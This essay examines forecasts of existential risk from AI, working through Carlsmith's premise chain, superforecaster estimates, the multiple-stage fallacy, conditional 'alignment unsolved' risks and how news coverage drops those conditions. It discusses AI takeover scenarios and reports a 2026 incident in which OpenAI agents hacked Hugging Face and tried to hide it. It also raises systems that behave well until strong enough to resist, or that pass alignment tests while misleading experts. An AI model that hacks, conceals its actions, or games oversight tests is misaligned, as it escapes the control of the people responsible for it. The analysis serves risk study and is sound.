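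In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new numbers for the steps. Earlier arrival of capable systems can't explain the whole increase, since raising the first premise to 100% brings the product to only about 8%. Carlsmith had probably also become more worried about some of the later steps.

Open Philanthropy then paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same premises to superforecasters. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Twelve other reviewers had also given estimates. The table includes estimates from three of them, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

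| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable systems | 65% | 80% | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Hard alignment | 40% | 58% | 75% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Major damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the steps | 5.1% | 0.2% | 30% | 44% | 0.00002% |
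| Stated overall risk | 5% | 1% | 30% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They put the chance of capable systems, strong incentives and hard alignment together at about 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Their total risk is lower because they expected people to contain the problem. Their estimates for the last three steps imply a 0.5% risk if the first three hold, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

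The superforecasters' 40% for the final premise is partly a moral judgement. Someone might expect AI systems to take over permanently and still think the future would go well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave 50% because he thought the systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than ours. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95% here, the product of their probabilities would have more than doubled, without any change in what they expected to happen.

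Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because the later deadline allows another 130 years. They considered AGI only half as likely by 2070 as Carlsmith's capable systems, which is harder to explain. The definitions differ, but perhaps not by enough to account for the gap.

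### Why the product and the direct answer differ

The superforecasters' direct answer of 1% is about five times the product of their steps. Part of the gap may come from multiplying medians, which can give a result that hardly anyone in the group believes. Here is an example with three forecasters and a two-step story:

| Forecaster | Step one | Step two, given step one | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
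| A | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Multiplying the median estimates for each step gives 1%, but the median estimate for the whole sequence is 8%, even though every forecaster's arithmetic is correct. With other numbers, the product of medians can be too high instead of too low.

The gap may also arise because forecasters don't fully account for the conditions. The 5% for disempowerment is conditional on AI systems having already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, despite every attempt to stop them. In that world, people's defences have proved weaker than most forecasters expect. Someone who pictures today's institutions facing today's AI will give too low a probability.

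Kokotajlo, who worried about this kind of error, gave an overall risk of 65% even though his steps multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' 1% is likewise a better summary of their opinion than 0.2%, because they gave it for the whole story. It isn't necessarily more accurate, since someone estimating the whole story at once can easily forget how many things have to happen.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

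In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the worry that long chains of steps produce probabilities that are too low. He was responding to an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%.

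By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's original numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two. Each success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the estimated chances of passing the later stages should have risen each time.

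Yudkowsky blames most of the error on poor conditioning. He adds that forecasters may leave out other routes to the same outcome. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied this to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He points out that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which yields 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares suspects that the format largely determined it.

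Soares's own answers show a milder version of the effect. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which multiply to 77%. Soares's quick answers to the six-step version multiplied to 69%, even though Soares was on guard against the fallacy. Carlsmith's two versions both give about 5%, but Carlsmith deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement proves little.

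A more recent chain has clearer faults. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6%.

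The blogger knew of the fallacy and replied that every step was conditional on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, thinks that saying so is not enough. The two 30% figures support Harms's view, because a failure of ordinary training would itself suggest that alignment is hard. If better methods then failed 60% of the time instead of 30%, the total would double to 5.2%. Harms also points out that the chain omits people deliberately misusing an AI system that obeys them. The blogger had put that risk at 8% in a separate estimate, about three times the chain's total.

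None of this shows that multiplying conditional probabilities usually gives too low an estimate. Silver's forecast is a single case, and events given a 2% chance sometimes happen. Kaufman (2016) notes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, and that estimating each step works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can check their estimate for each step against data on past customers, and nobody has such data for the disempowerment of humanity.

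Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) works. Kaufman replied that the probability of each step was already conditional on the earlier ones and that there was only one realistic route to success. But Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched the earlier steps happen. An early version of the estimate had also included so many kinds of "other" failure that their combined probability was 75%.

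### Whether survival needs many things to go right

Carlsmith's report makes catastrophe depend on six things happening, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails to happen. Soares thinks this is backwards, and that survival is what requires several things to go right. As an illustration, Soares supposes that surviving to 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Moderate probabilities for each step therefore produce a low estimate of risk when every step is needed for catastrophe, and a high estimate when every step is needed for survival.

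Lifland makes a related argument by comparing the problem to a board game, in which players aim for positions that make winning likely. To be safe, humanity has to reach and stay in a state where nobody deploys an AI system that could take over. If 20 developers could each build such a system, and each independently has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 avoid it is only about 36%. Carlsmith's steps can lead readers to overlook this by picturing one system and one developer.

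Carlsmith answers that survival doesn't need everything on Soares's list. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it turns out to be easy. If survival were certain with all three advantages and 30% likely otherwise, its total probability would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%, which is about twice Soares's illustrative figure. Likewise, Lifland's argument is weaker if developers learn from one another's accidents, or if a safe AI system can help to stop a dangerous one.

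*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* explains that a forecaster can inflate the probability of an event by listing more and more routes to it and giving each a modest chance. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a combined probability of 40%. In Harms's example, a forecaster with no particular view of 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in that year, but doing the same for each of 100 years would imply a 63% chance of extinction.

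A chain of steps leading to catastrophe and a chain leading to survival should in principle imply the same risk, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. A forecaster can therefore build both and compare them. If the catastrophe chain gives a 5% risk and the survival chain gives a 50% chance of survival, at least one contains a bad estimate or leaves out a route to its outcome.

### What the steps reveal about a disagreement

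The better reason to use steps is that they show where people disagree, which was Carlsmith's stated purpose in publishing numbers. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Those totals don't show why the reviewers disagree, but comparing the steps shows that most of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from hard alignment, where Carlsmith's number is 400 times as high, and disempowerment, where it is 80 times as high.

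Splitting a risk into steps can also reveal disagreement between people whose overall estimates match. Two reviewers, Wallace and one who was anonymous, both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance of capable systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of major damage if the earlier conditions held. The anonymous reviewer gave almost the opposite estimates, 90% for capable systems and 10% for major damage.

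The arrival of capable systems, which fast progress since 2021 has made look much more likely, should change these two people's estimates by very different amounts. If their other numbers stay the same, Wallace's total rises to about 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's rises only to 2.5%. A survey that recorded only their overall figures would not have shown this difference.

Carlsmith accepts that a forecaster can split a scenario into too many steps, but thinks some scenarios do require several things to happen. For example, nobody should object to multiplying the chances of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark on the same day. For AI, Carlsmith sees at least two separate claims, that the technology arrives and that people then fail to control it, and considers three a reasonable minimum. If a factor such as government competence affects several steps,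 Carlsmith would make it a separate step. This seems the right remedy for poor conditioning, although it works only for shared causes the forecaster has thought of.

### Drawing each step at random

All of these chains use one number per step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, instead uses the whole range of survey answers for each step. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and asked them to assume that AGI had been invented. The questions had no 2070 deadline and excluded disasters in which someone deliberately orders an AI to do harm.

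Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk, fairly close to the 23.2% average when respondents estimated the whole risk directly. In the essay's simulation, a computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations.

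About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Pooling them with the geometric mean of odds gave the essay's headline figure of 1.6%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that most people had overestimated it because they reasoned from averages.

A two-step example shows how the typical result can be so far below the mean. Suppose half of the experts give each step 10% and the other half give it 90%. Drawing the two steps separately produces these results:

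| Answers drawn | How often | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 25% | 1% |
| One of each | 50% | 9% |
| 90% and 90% | 25% | 81% |

Suppose collapse requires two steps, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. Multiplying the two estimates gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, their mean is 25%, and their geometric mean of odds is about 12.5%. The median is low because one low estimate makes the product low, even if the other is high. Adding more steps tends to widen the gap between the mean and the typical result.

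If the rows of this table really were four equally likely draws of the true risk, the probability of catastrophe would be the mean, 25%, and most of the disasters would come from the 81% cases. In the essay's simulation, the plain mean of the results was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. (It is below 18.7% because the essay averaged the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which here comes out higher than the plain mean.)

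Random drawing can also pair an optimist's number for one step with a pessimist's for another, although people who fear one step often fear the rest too, as Kokotajlo's answers show. In the two-step example, if the experts who gave 90% for one step also gave 90% for the other, half of the results would be 1% and half 81%, and the mean would rise to 41%. The essay acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to such correlations.

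A more basic problem is that a spread of opinions is not a spread of real risk levels. Suppose one person thinks humanity faces a 50% risk whatever anyone does. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both will answer 50% in a survey, so the essay's method treats them the same, even though only the second thinks we might live in a low-risk world.

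If all 42 respondents had thought like the second person, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty about the level of risk, even though every respondent would have been extremely uncertain about it. So the finding that half of the results were below 3% shows how often mixing different respondents' answers gives a small product, not that there is a 50% chance that AI is nearly safe. To estimate that chance, a survey would have to ask each person how likely they think alignment is to be easy, and how large the risk would be if it were.

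## The risk if alignment is not solved

People often describe the danger from AI as the risk "if alignment is not solved". This condition can describe at least four situations, and a forecaster could give very different risks for each without contradicting themselves.

### Four readings of the condition

The mildest reading is that the people who now work on alignment stop doing so. AI companies would still employ engineers who want their products to work as intended, and those engineers might solve the alignment problem.

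A stronger reading of "alignment is not solved" is that nobody has a reliable method for aligning powerful AI by the time someone builds it. People could still avoid disaster if the developers decided not to deploy the system, or if an unreliable method happened to work.

The condition can also mean that the systems companies deploy are actually misaligned and pursue goals that neither their developers nor their users intended. Even then, people might notice and shut the systems down, or the misalignment might be too slight to do much harm.

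Finally, some people use "alignment failed" to mean that a misaligned AI has already killed everyone or taken control. The risk of disaster is then 100% by definition, which doesn't help anyone judge how likely the disaster is.

The law of total probability, which also gave the overall risk in the nuclear war example, provides a test for all such claims. If D is the disaster and A is the condition, then

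P(D) = P(D | A) P(A) + P(D | not A) P(not A)

The overall risk of disaster is a weighted average of the risk if alignment is solved and the risk if it isn't, so it must lie between them. It also can't be lower than the probability that alignment stays unsolved multiplied by the risk in that case. Someone who gives a 5% risk overall and a 99% risk if alignment is unsolved must therefore think there is at most about a 5% chance that it stays unsolved. If they think that chance is 50%, one of their numbers is wrong, or they have changed what they mean by "disaster" or "unsolved" between estimates.

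The risk depends on what "alignment is not solved" means, as a hypothetical example shows. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that no reliable alignment method exists when someone builds powerful AI. Without a method, the chance that the deployed systems are misaligned is 50%. With one, the chance is still 10%, because a developer might not use it. The risk of disaster is 40% if the systems are misaligned and 1% if they are aligned. The chance of misaligned systems is then 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 34%, and the overall risk is 0.34 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.01 = 14.3%. The forecaster also thinks that if today's alignment researchers stopped work, the chance of having no method would rise to 80%.

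| What the forecaster supposes | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Alignment researchers stop work | 17.4% |
| No reliable method exists | 20.5% |
| The deployed systems are misaligned | 40% |
| Alignment has failed disastrously | 100% |

All five figures follow from one set of beliefs. A journalist could report any of the last four as this person's risk "if alignment is not solved".

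### If alignment researchers stopped work

In November 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, answered two questions about the mildest reading of "alignment is not solved". The first was whether AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if everyone then working on alignment continued. The second was whether it would do so if the alignment community stopped all work directly intended to make AI safer that same day. The community included MIRI, the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, several academic groups and some independent researchers.

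Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the later reviewers of Carlsmith's report, put the probability of catastrophe at 53% if the community continued its work and 93% if it stopped. A critic calculated that the work would therefore remove 40 of the 93 percentage points, giving it about a 43% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The critic also noted that the 93% figure left only a 7% chance that humanity would be safe for any other reason, such as AI developers solving the problem themselves or the whole concern being mistaken.

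The critic found it odd to be so hopeful about one small community and so pessimistic about everyone else. Companies have to make their systems do roughly what people want, if only to sell them. If the problem is easy enough for that community to have a 43% chance of solving it, others should have a fair chance too.

Kokotajlo answered that the figures were quick intuitions and could easily contain a silly mistake, but on reflection kept the 7%. Kokotajlo expected that, without the community, less capable people would put in less effort, and much of it would miss the real problem. Kokotajlo now had more doubts about the 53%, which was perhaps too optimistic about what the community could achieve.

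A misreading by another respondent explains part of the gap more simply. The respondent took the question to describe a world in which nobody cares about safety, which would clearly be more dangerous than a world missing only one group of researchers, as the question specified. After noticing the mistake, the respondent lowered the second estimate.

A different participant gave 70% if the community stopped and 40% overall, then cut the 70% to 60% to fit the 40% better. The law of total probability did not require this change. The whole community was almost certain not to stop overnight, so its condition had a weight close to zero, and either figure was compatible with 40% overall. The change did affect how much the participant thought the community's work was worth. At 70%, the community had a 43% chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe, the same as in Kokotajlo's answers, and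 at 60% it had a 33% chance. (Both calculations assume that the community never causes a catastrophe itself.)

Kokotajlo's 93% therefore helps in judging how much he thought alignment research mattered, but it was not a forecast of what would happen. Anyone who quoted it alone as a p(doom) would overstate his expected risk by 40 percentage points.

### What Bensinger's survey measured

Six months later, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). Both questions asked for the chance that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The cause in the first question was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the second it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median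 answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

Both questions asked for the chance that a disaster happens and has a particular cause, so the second median of 30% is not the risk of disaster if AI systems turn out misaligned. Each answer is roughly that risk multiplied by the chance of misaligned systems. The survey did not collect estimates of that chance, so the conditional risk cannot be calculated from its results. For a respondent who answered 30%, the conditional risk would be 50% if they thought the chance of misaligned systems was 60%, and 75% if they thought it was 40%.

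The first question also needed a standard for "enough" research. Bensinger suggested in the notes imagining a world where ten thousand top researchers work together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrives. The question was whether the future would be drastically worse than in that world. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should therefore answer close to zero, because no amount of research would help, but could still give a very high answer to the second question.

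One respondent gave 26% and 66%, reasoning that the company building the AI might apply an alignment solution badly, safe systems might always lose out to more capable ones, or the problem might have no solution. Another gave 20% and 90%, saying that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

Other comments show how much one person's answer could depend on how they read the question. A respondent who gave 50% to the second question worried that it could be true in "vacuous" ways. For example, humanity might need advanced AI to reach the best futures but never build it. Its weaker systems would not do everything people want, and the future would be far worse than it could have been, but nobody would call this a misalignment disaster. On the most plausible narrow reading, the respondent's answer fell to about 15%.

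Another respondent's estimate fell from 56% to 38% when they read the question literally, because the people deploying an AI might have bad intentions, and an AI that disobeyed them could make the future better. Neither respondent had changed their mind about AI.

The medians also depend on who replied. Among those who said they worked at MIRI, the median answer to the second question was 70%. Leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers the overall median from 30% to 26%. Bensinger warned that following an online discussion of the subject, or knowing that Bensinger put a high probability on AI risk, might have influenced respondents.

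A survey run at about the same time by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett makes the medians harder to interpret. Its 75 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse. One person couldn't consistently rate a broader event as less likely than a narrower one it includes, but the two surveys had different respondents. Only one of the 43 people who stated an affiliation in the broader survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. The broader survey was also multiple choice, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

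### A correction to Samotsvety's forecasts

Readers can confuse the conditions on forecasts even when forecasters define them carefully. In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) estimated a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070. The newsletter *Future Matters* divided the first figure by the second and reported that takeover made up about two-thirds of the total AI risk.

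Eli Lifland, who had written up the forecasts, pointed out that the 38% was conditional on AGI and the 25% was not. Samotsvety had also given an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100 (AI that would profoundly change the economy). If a takeover requires such AI, the chance of a takeover once it exists is 0.25 / 0.81, or about 31%. Dividing this by 38% gives 82%, and the newsletter changed its text to "roughly four fifths".

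The corrected share is more accurate but still rough, because the 81% is for arrival by 2100, while the 38% is conditional on arrival by 2070. An early AGI would probably be more dangerous, since people would have less time to prepare and there would be more years before 2100 in which a takeover could happen. Samotsvety's 25% and 81% are also both conditional on no earlier catastrophe stopping AI development. If there were a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, the unconditional risk of takeover would be 22.5%.

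The 11 Samotsvety forecasters' estimates of the probability of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The combined estimate was 14% for the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining the group.

None of these figures is an estimate of the risk if alignment is not solved. The 38% averages over futures in which people solve alignment before AGI and futures in which they don't. If the forecasters considered these equally likely and saw no risk when alignment is solved, their estimate of the risk when it isn't would be 76%.

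### When alignment proves hard

Carlsmith's chain of premises is closer to the reading of "not solved" in which no reliable alignment method exists. If the first three premises hold, including the one that alignment is hard, the combined probability of the rest is about 25% by Carlsmith's estimates and 0.5% by the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters nevertheless put the probability that alignment is hard at 58%, higher than Carlsmith's 40%. Using their numbers for the first three premises would raise Carlsmith's estimate of the total risk from about 5% to 10%, while using his would lower theirs from 0.2% to 0.1%. Persuading a superforecaster that alignment is hard would therefore do very little to narrow the gap between the two estimates.

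The same chain also shows how the answer changes as the condition includes more of the disaster.

| What the forecaster supposes | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.2% |
| AI is capable, people want to deploy it, and alignment is hard | 25% | 0.5% |
| Deployed systems have also done over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power | 38% | 2% |
| Nearly all of humanity has also permanently lost power | 95% | 40% |

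Multiplying medians may understate the superforecasters' concern, since they directly estimated the probability of the whole scenario at 1%. Their first three steps have a combined probability of about 42%. Even if all of that 1% comes from futures in which those steps happen, the risk in those futures is 0.01 / 0.42, or 2.4%, which is about a tenth of Carlsmith's 25%.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most on what happens after AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the problem then grows until humanity loses power, and the superforecasters gave 5%. For 5% to be right, people would have to correct the problem in 19 cases out of 20. Failures would have to come early enough for people to survive them and be obvious enough for people to recognise their cause. Governments and companies would then have to withdraw or repair the systems before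 a worse failure, even if the systems were very profitable.

Carlsmith's figure implies that people succeed in correcting the problem in 60% of cases, but it allows a much greater chance of failure. Systems could behave well until they are strong enough to resist, or companies could fix a visible fault and leave its cause in place. Competition could also lead one developer to keep running a system that another has withdrawn.

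*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Soares drew some hope from the incident because it exposed part of the danger in public without any known lasting harm. A society that learns from such incidents might avoid more harmful ones.

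The response was slow, however. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May, and that the company did not disclose this until the end of July. The public learned only in August that the incident was much worse than the first announcements suggested. Two months would be a long time with a system that could do serious damage in days. But the incident can't settle whether 5% or 40% is right, because it caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and a loss that large would probably produce a much stronger response.

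### If anyone builds superintelligence

The best-known claim of near-certain disaster comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would develop goals its makers never intended and would almost certainly end human life. The title omits the condition about techniques, which is quoted here from Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas.

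The claim applies only if someone builds superintelligence without a reliable method for aligning it. It doesn't include a date or assume that anyone will build such a system. A person could fully accept the claim and still be optimistic if they expected governments to ban superintelligence, or researchers to find much better methods first.

MIRI's own introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), is more cautious. It calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It says that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. If "very likely" means 90% each time, the probability of both is 81%. *The Problem* also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

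In October 2026, Soares gave an unconditional estimate of more than 50% that humanity doesn't have another decade, but added that this outcome was not inevitable. This estimate is consistent with the earlier conditional claim if Soares also expects someone to build superintelligence soon. Suppose the risk is 95% if someone builds it with current methods within ten years, and 2% otherwise. The total risk then exceeds 50% only if the chance of someone building it that way within ten years is above about 52%.

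By the same calculation, most of LEAP's experts seem to reject the book's claim. Their median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 2%. A typical expert who accepted a 95% risk from superintelligence would have to put the chance of anyone building it with current methods by 2050 at about 2% or less. More likely, they expect such a system to be much less dangerous than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

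*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, splits the argument for doom into two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The book's conditional claim concerns only the second, so a good argument that progress will stall or that governments will ban superintelligence doesn't refute it. A critic has to explain why powerful AI built with current methods would have acceptable goals, or how people could stop it if it didn't.

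The chain of probabilities that Bentham's Bulldog offered in reply gives a 2.9% risk of death once someone builds superintelligence. The risk rises to 9.6% if ordinary training has failed to align the system, and to 32% if better methods have failed too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether ordinary training and the better methods work. If both fail, the blogger also sees a serious risk, though death is still far from certain.

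Gioino reports that Soares defends the near-certainty by comparing it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Soares is sure he would lose but can't say which piece would deliver checkmate. The comparison answers critics who find one particular disaster scenario far-fetched, because a strong opponent has many ways to win. But it applies only if the opponent is far stronger and wants to win. It doesn't fit an AI system that is weaker than expected or has no reason to fight people, so it supports only the last part of the argument.

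Others doubt the forecasters. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) points out that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and that many other predictions of catastrophe have failed. This is a fair reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, though Shariatmadari acknowledges that someone can be overconfident and still be right.

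The nanotechnology prediction had a date, so everyone could see it was wrong. The book's claim can't fail in the same way until someone builds superintelligence. Even if that superintelligence were safe, defenders could make the claim unfalsifiable by deciding that its makers must have used sufficiently different methods. To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to say in advance which new techniques would count as different enough.

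### Even odds without a slowdown

On November 26, 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to family members. Jurkovic put the probability that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 at about 50%, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jurkovic presented the numbers as a personal assessment and has previously acknowledged seeing more risk than many peers.

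Jurkovic's condition is about policy, and it may hold whether or not anyone solves alignment. The 50% therefore has to allow for researchers finding a reliable method without a slowdown. Two of the dangers in the letter could also arise from AI systems that do exactly what their users want. Criminals could use such a system to help build a biological weapon, or political and business leaders could hand too many decisions to machines. If Jurkovic's estimate is right, the risk is presumably higher than 50% if the condition holds and alignment remains unsolved.

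The letter's unconditional risk depends on how likely a slowdown is and how much it would help. If the risk by 2030 is 50% without a slowdown and 15% with one, a 20% chance of a slowdown gives an unconditional risk of 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 43%. A 60% chance gives 29%.

The condition alone can't explain the gap between Jurkovic's 50% and the 0.47% chance that AIRO's AI models gave to an AI-caused global catastrophe by the end of 2030. If both were estimating the same event, and Jurkovic's figure were correct, AIRO's would require a slowdown to be more than 99% likely. The events do differ, because AI could disempower humanity without killing a tenth of it. But unless Jurkovic expects almost all of the danger to take that form, the two forecasts also imply different levels of risk for the same event.

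Jurkovic also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. This estimate covers severe disruption of everyday life as well as an AI takeover, so it describes a different event from the 2030 figure, and the two can't be used together to calculate a yearly rate.

### How the condition gets lost

Faisal's headline kept Jurkovic's condition, ending with "Without a Slowdown". Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), published the same day, omitted it from the headline and summary. A reader who saw only those would have to assume that a slowdown was impossible or would make no difference. That is nearly the opposite of Jurkovic's message, since the letter called for international rules to slow AI development.

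A warning from Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, was reported in a similar way. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Citizen's *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) kept the word "could" but gave the condition, that nobody slows AI development before superintelligence emerges, only in the short description shown when people share the article online.

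Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries that people will repeat Coxon's warning as a date. The paper points out that predicting dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will kill everyone by the same year. The word "could" doesn't give a probability for any of these steps. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both say that it could happen.

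Sometimes a reader can't tell whether an estimate is conditional. A New York Times profile, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. If this estimate was unconditional, Yudkowsky must have thought there was almost no chance of anyone preventing dangerous superintelligence, since even a 2% chance of a permanent ban that kept people safe would limit the probability to 98%.

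Yudkowsky may well have been that pessimistic. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a 2022 post in which he called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". But the 99.5% could equally have been the risk if companies carry on as they are, and the quotation doesn't show which it was.

Careful summaries can also omit the conditions a probability depends on. *AI Probability Trees*, a short guide to Carlsmith's report, lists a 65% probability that misaligned systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage, without repeating that this figure assumes the three earlier premises are true. Someone who read only that line would think Carlsmith expected such damage by 2070. Carlsmith's overall probability for it is 13.5%, the product of the probabilities for the first four steps.

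## Conditioning on things that can be measured

Nobody has the authority to rule that alignment has been solved, so nobody can settle a forecast that depends on it. Forecasters therefore look for an observable substitute condition that would give them much the same information.

The most direct attempt is in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the full report on the 2023 follow-up to the XPT. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that "most people who thought about this carefully agree should work". A panel of experts chosen by the participants most concerned about AI would judge whether this had happened. The concerned group and the sceptics both gave it a 5% chance. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with such a solution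 and about 24% without one. The sceptics' median was 0.1% either way.

Forecasts of the risk if alignment is not solved rarely give the condition a date and say who will judge whether it is met. The 24% forecast does both, but it hardly differs from the 25% the concerned group gave at the start with no condition. The group already expected no solution by 2030, so learning that there was none would barely change their forecast. The condition also leaves open whether someone finds a solution in 2035, or whether companies would use one. Participants spent about ten minutes on the forecast, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the answers may mostly show how much people trusted the chosen experts.

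### What makes a good substitute

For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a team of question writers turned experts' loose ideas about AI risk into questions that could be resolved. They drafted several versions of each question and checked how much of the original idea each one kept. They also looked for ways a question could resolve as "yes" without the important event happening, or as "no" even though it had happened. If a threshold made the answer nearly certain, they changed the threshold.

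A popular question on forecasting websites was whether OpenAI would announce by June 30, 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. The question is easy to settle, but OpenAI could make the announcement and be wrong, or another company could solve the problem first.

For their own version, McCaslin and colleagues asked whether, by 2070, there would be an AGI system that does well on the best available alignment tests and that surveyed experts believe is aligned. This condition is harder to satisfy with a public announcement alone. But a system that behaves well only during testing could pass the tests and mislead the experts. Any observable substitute for alignment has some weakness of this kind, which is one reason to condition on what AI can do instead.

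### Slow and rapid progress

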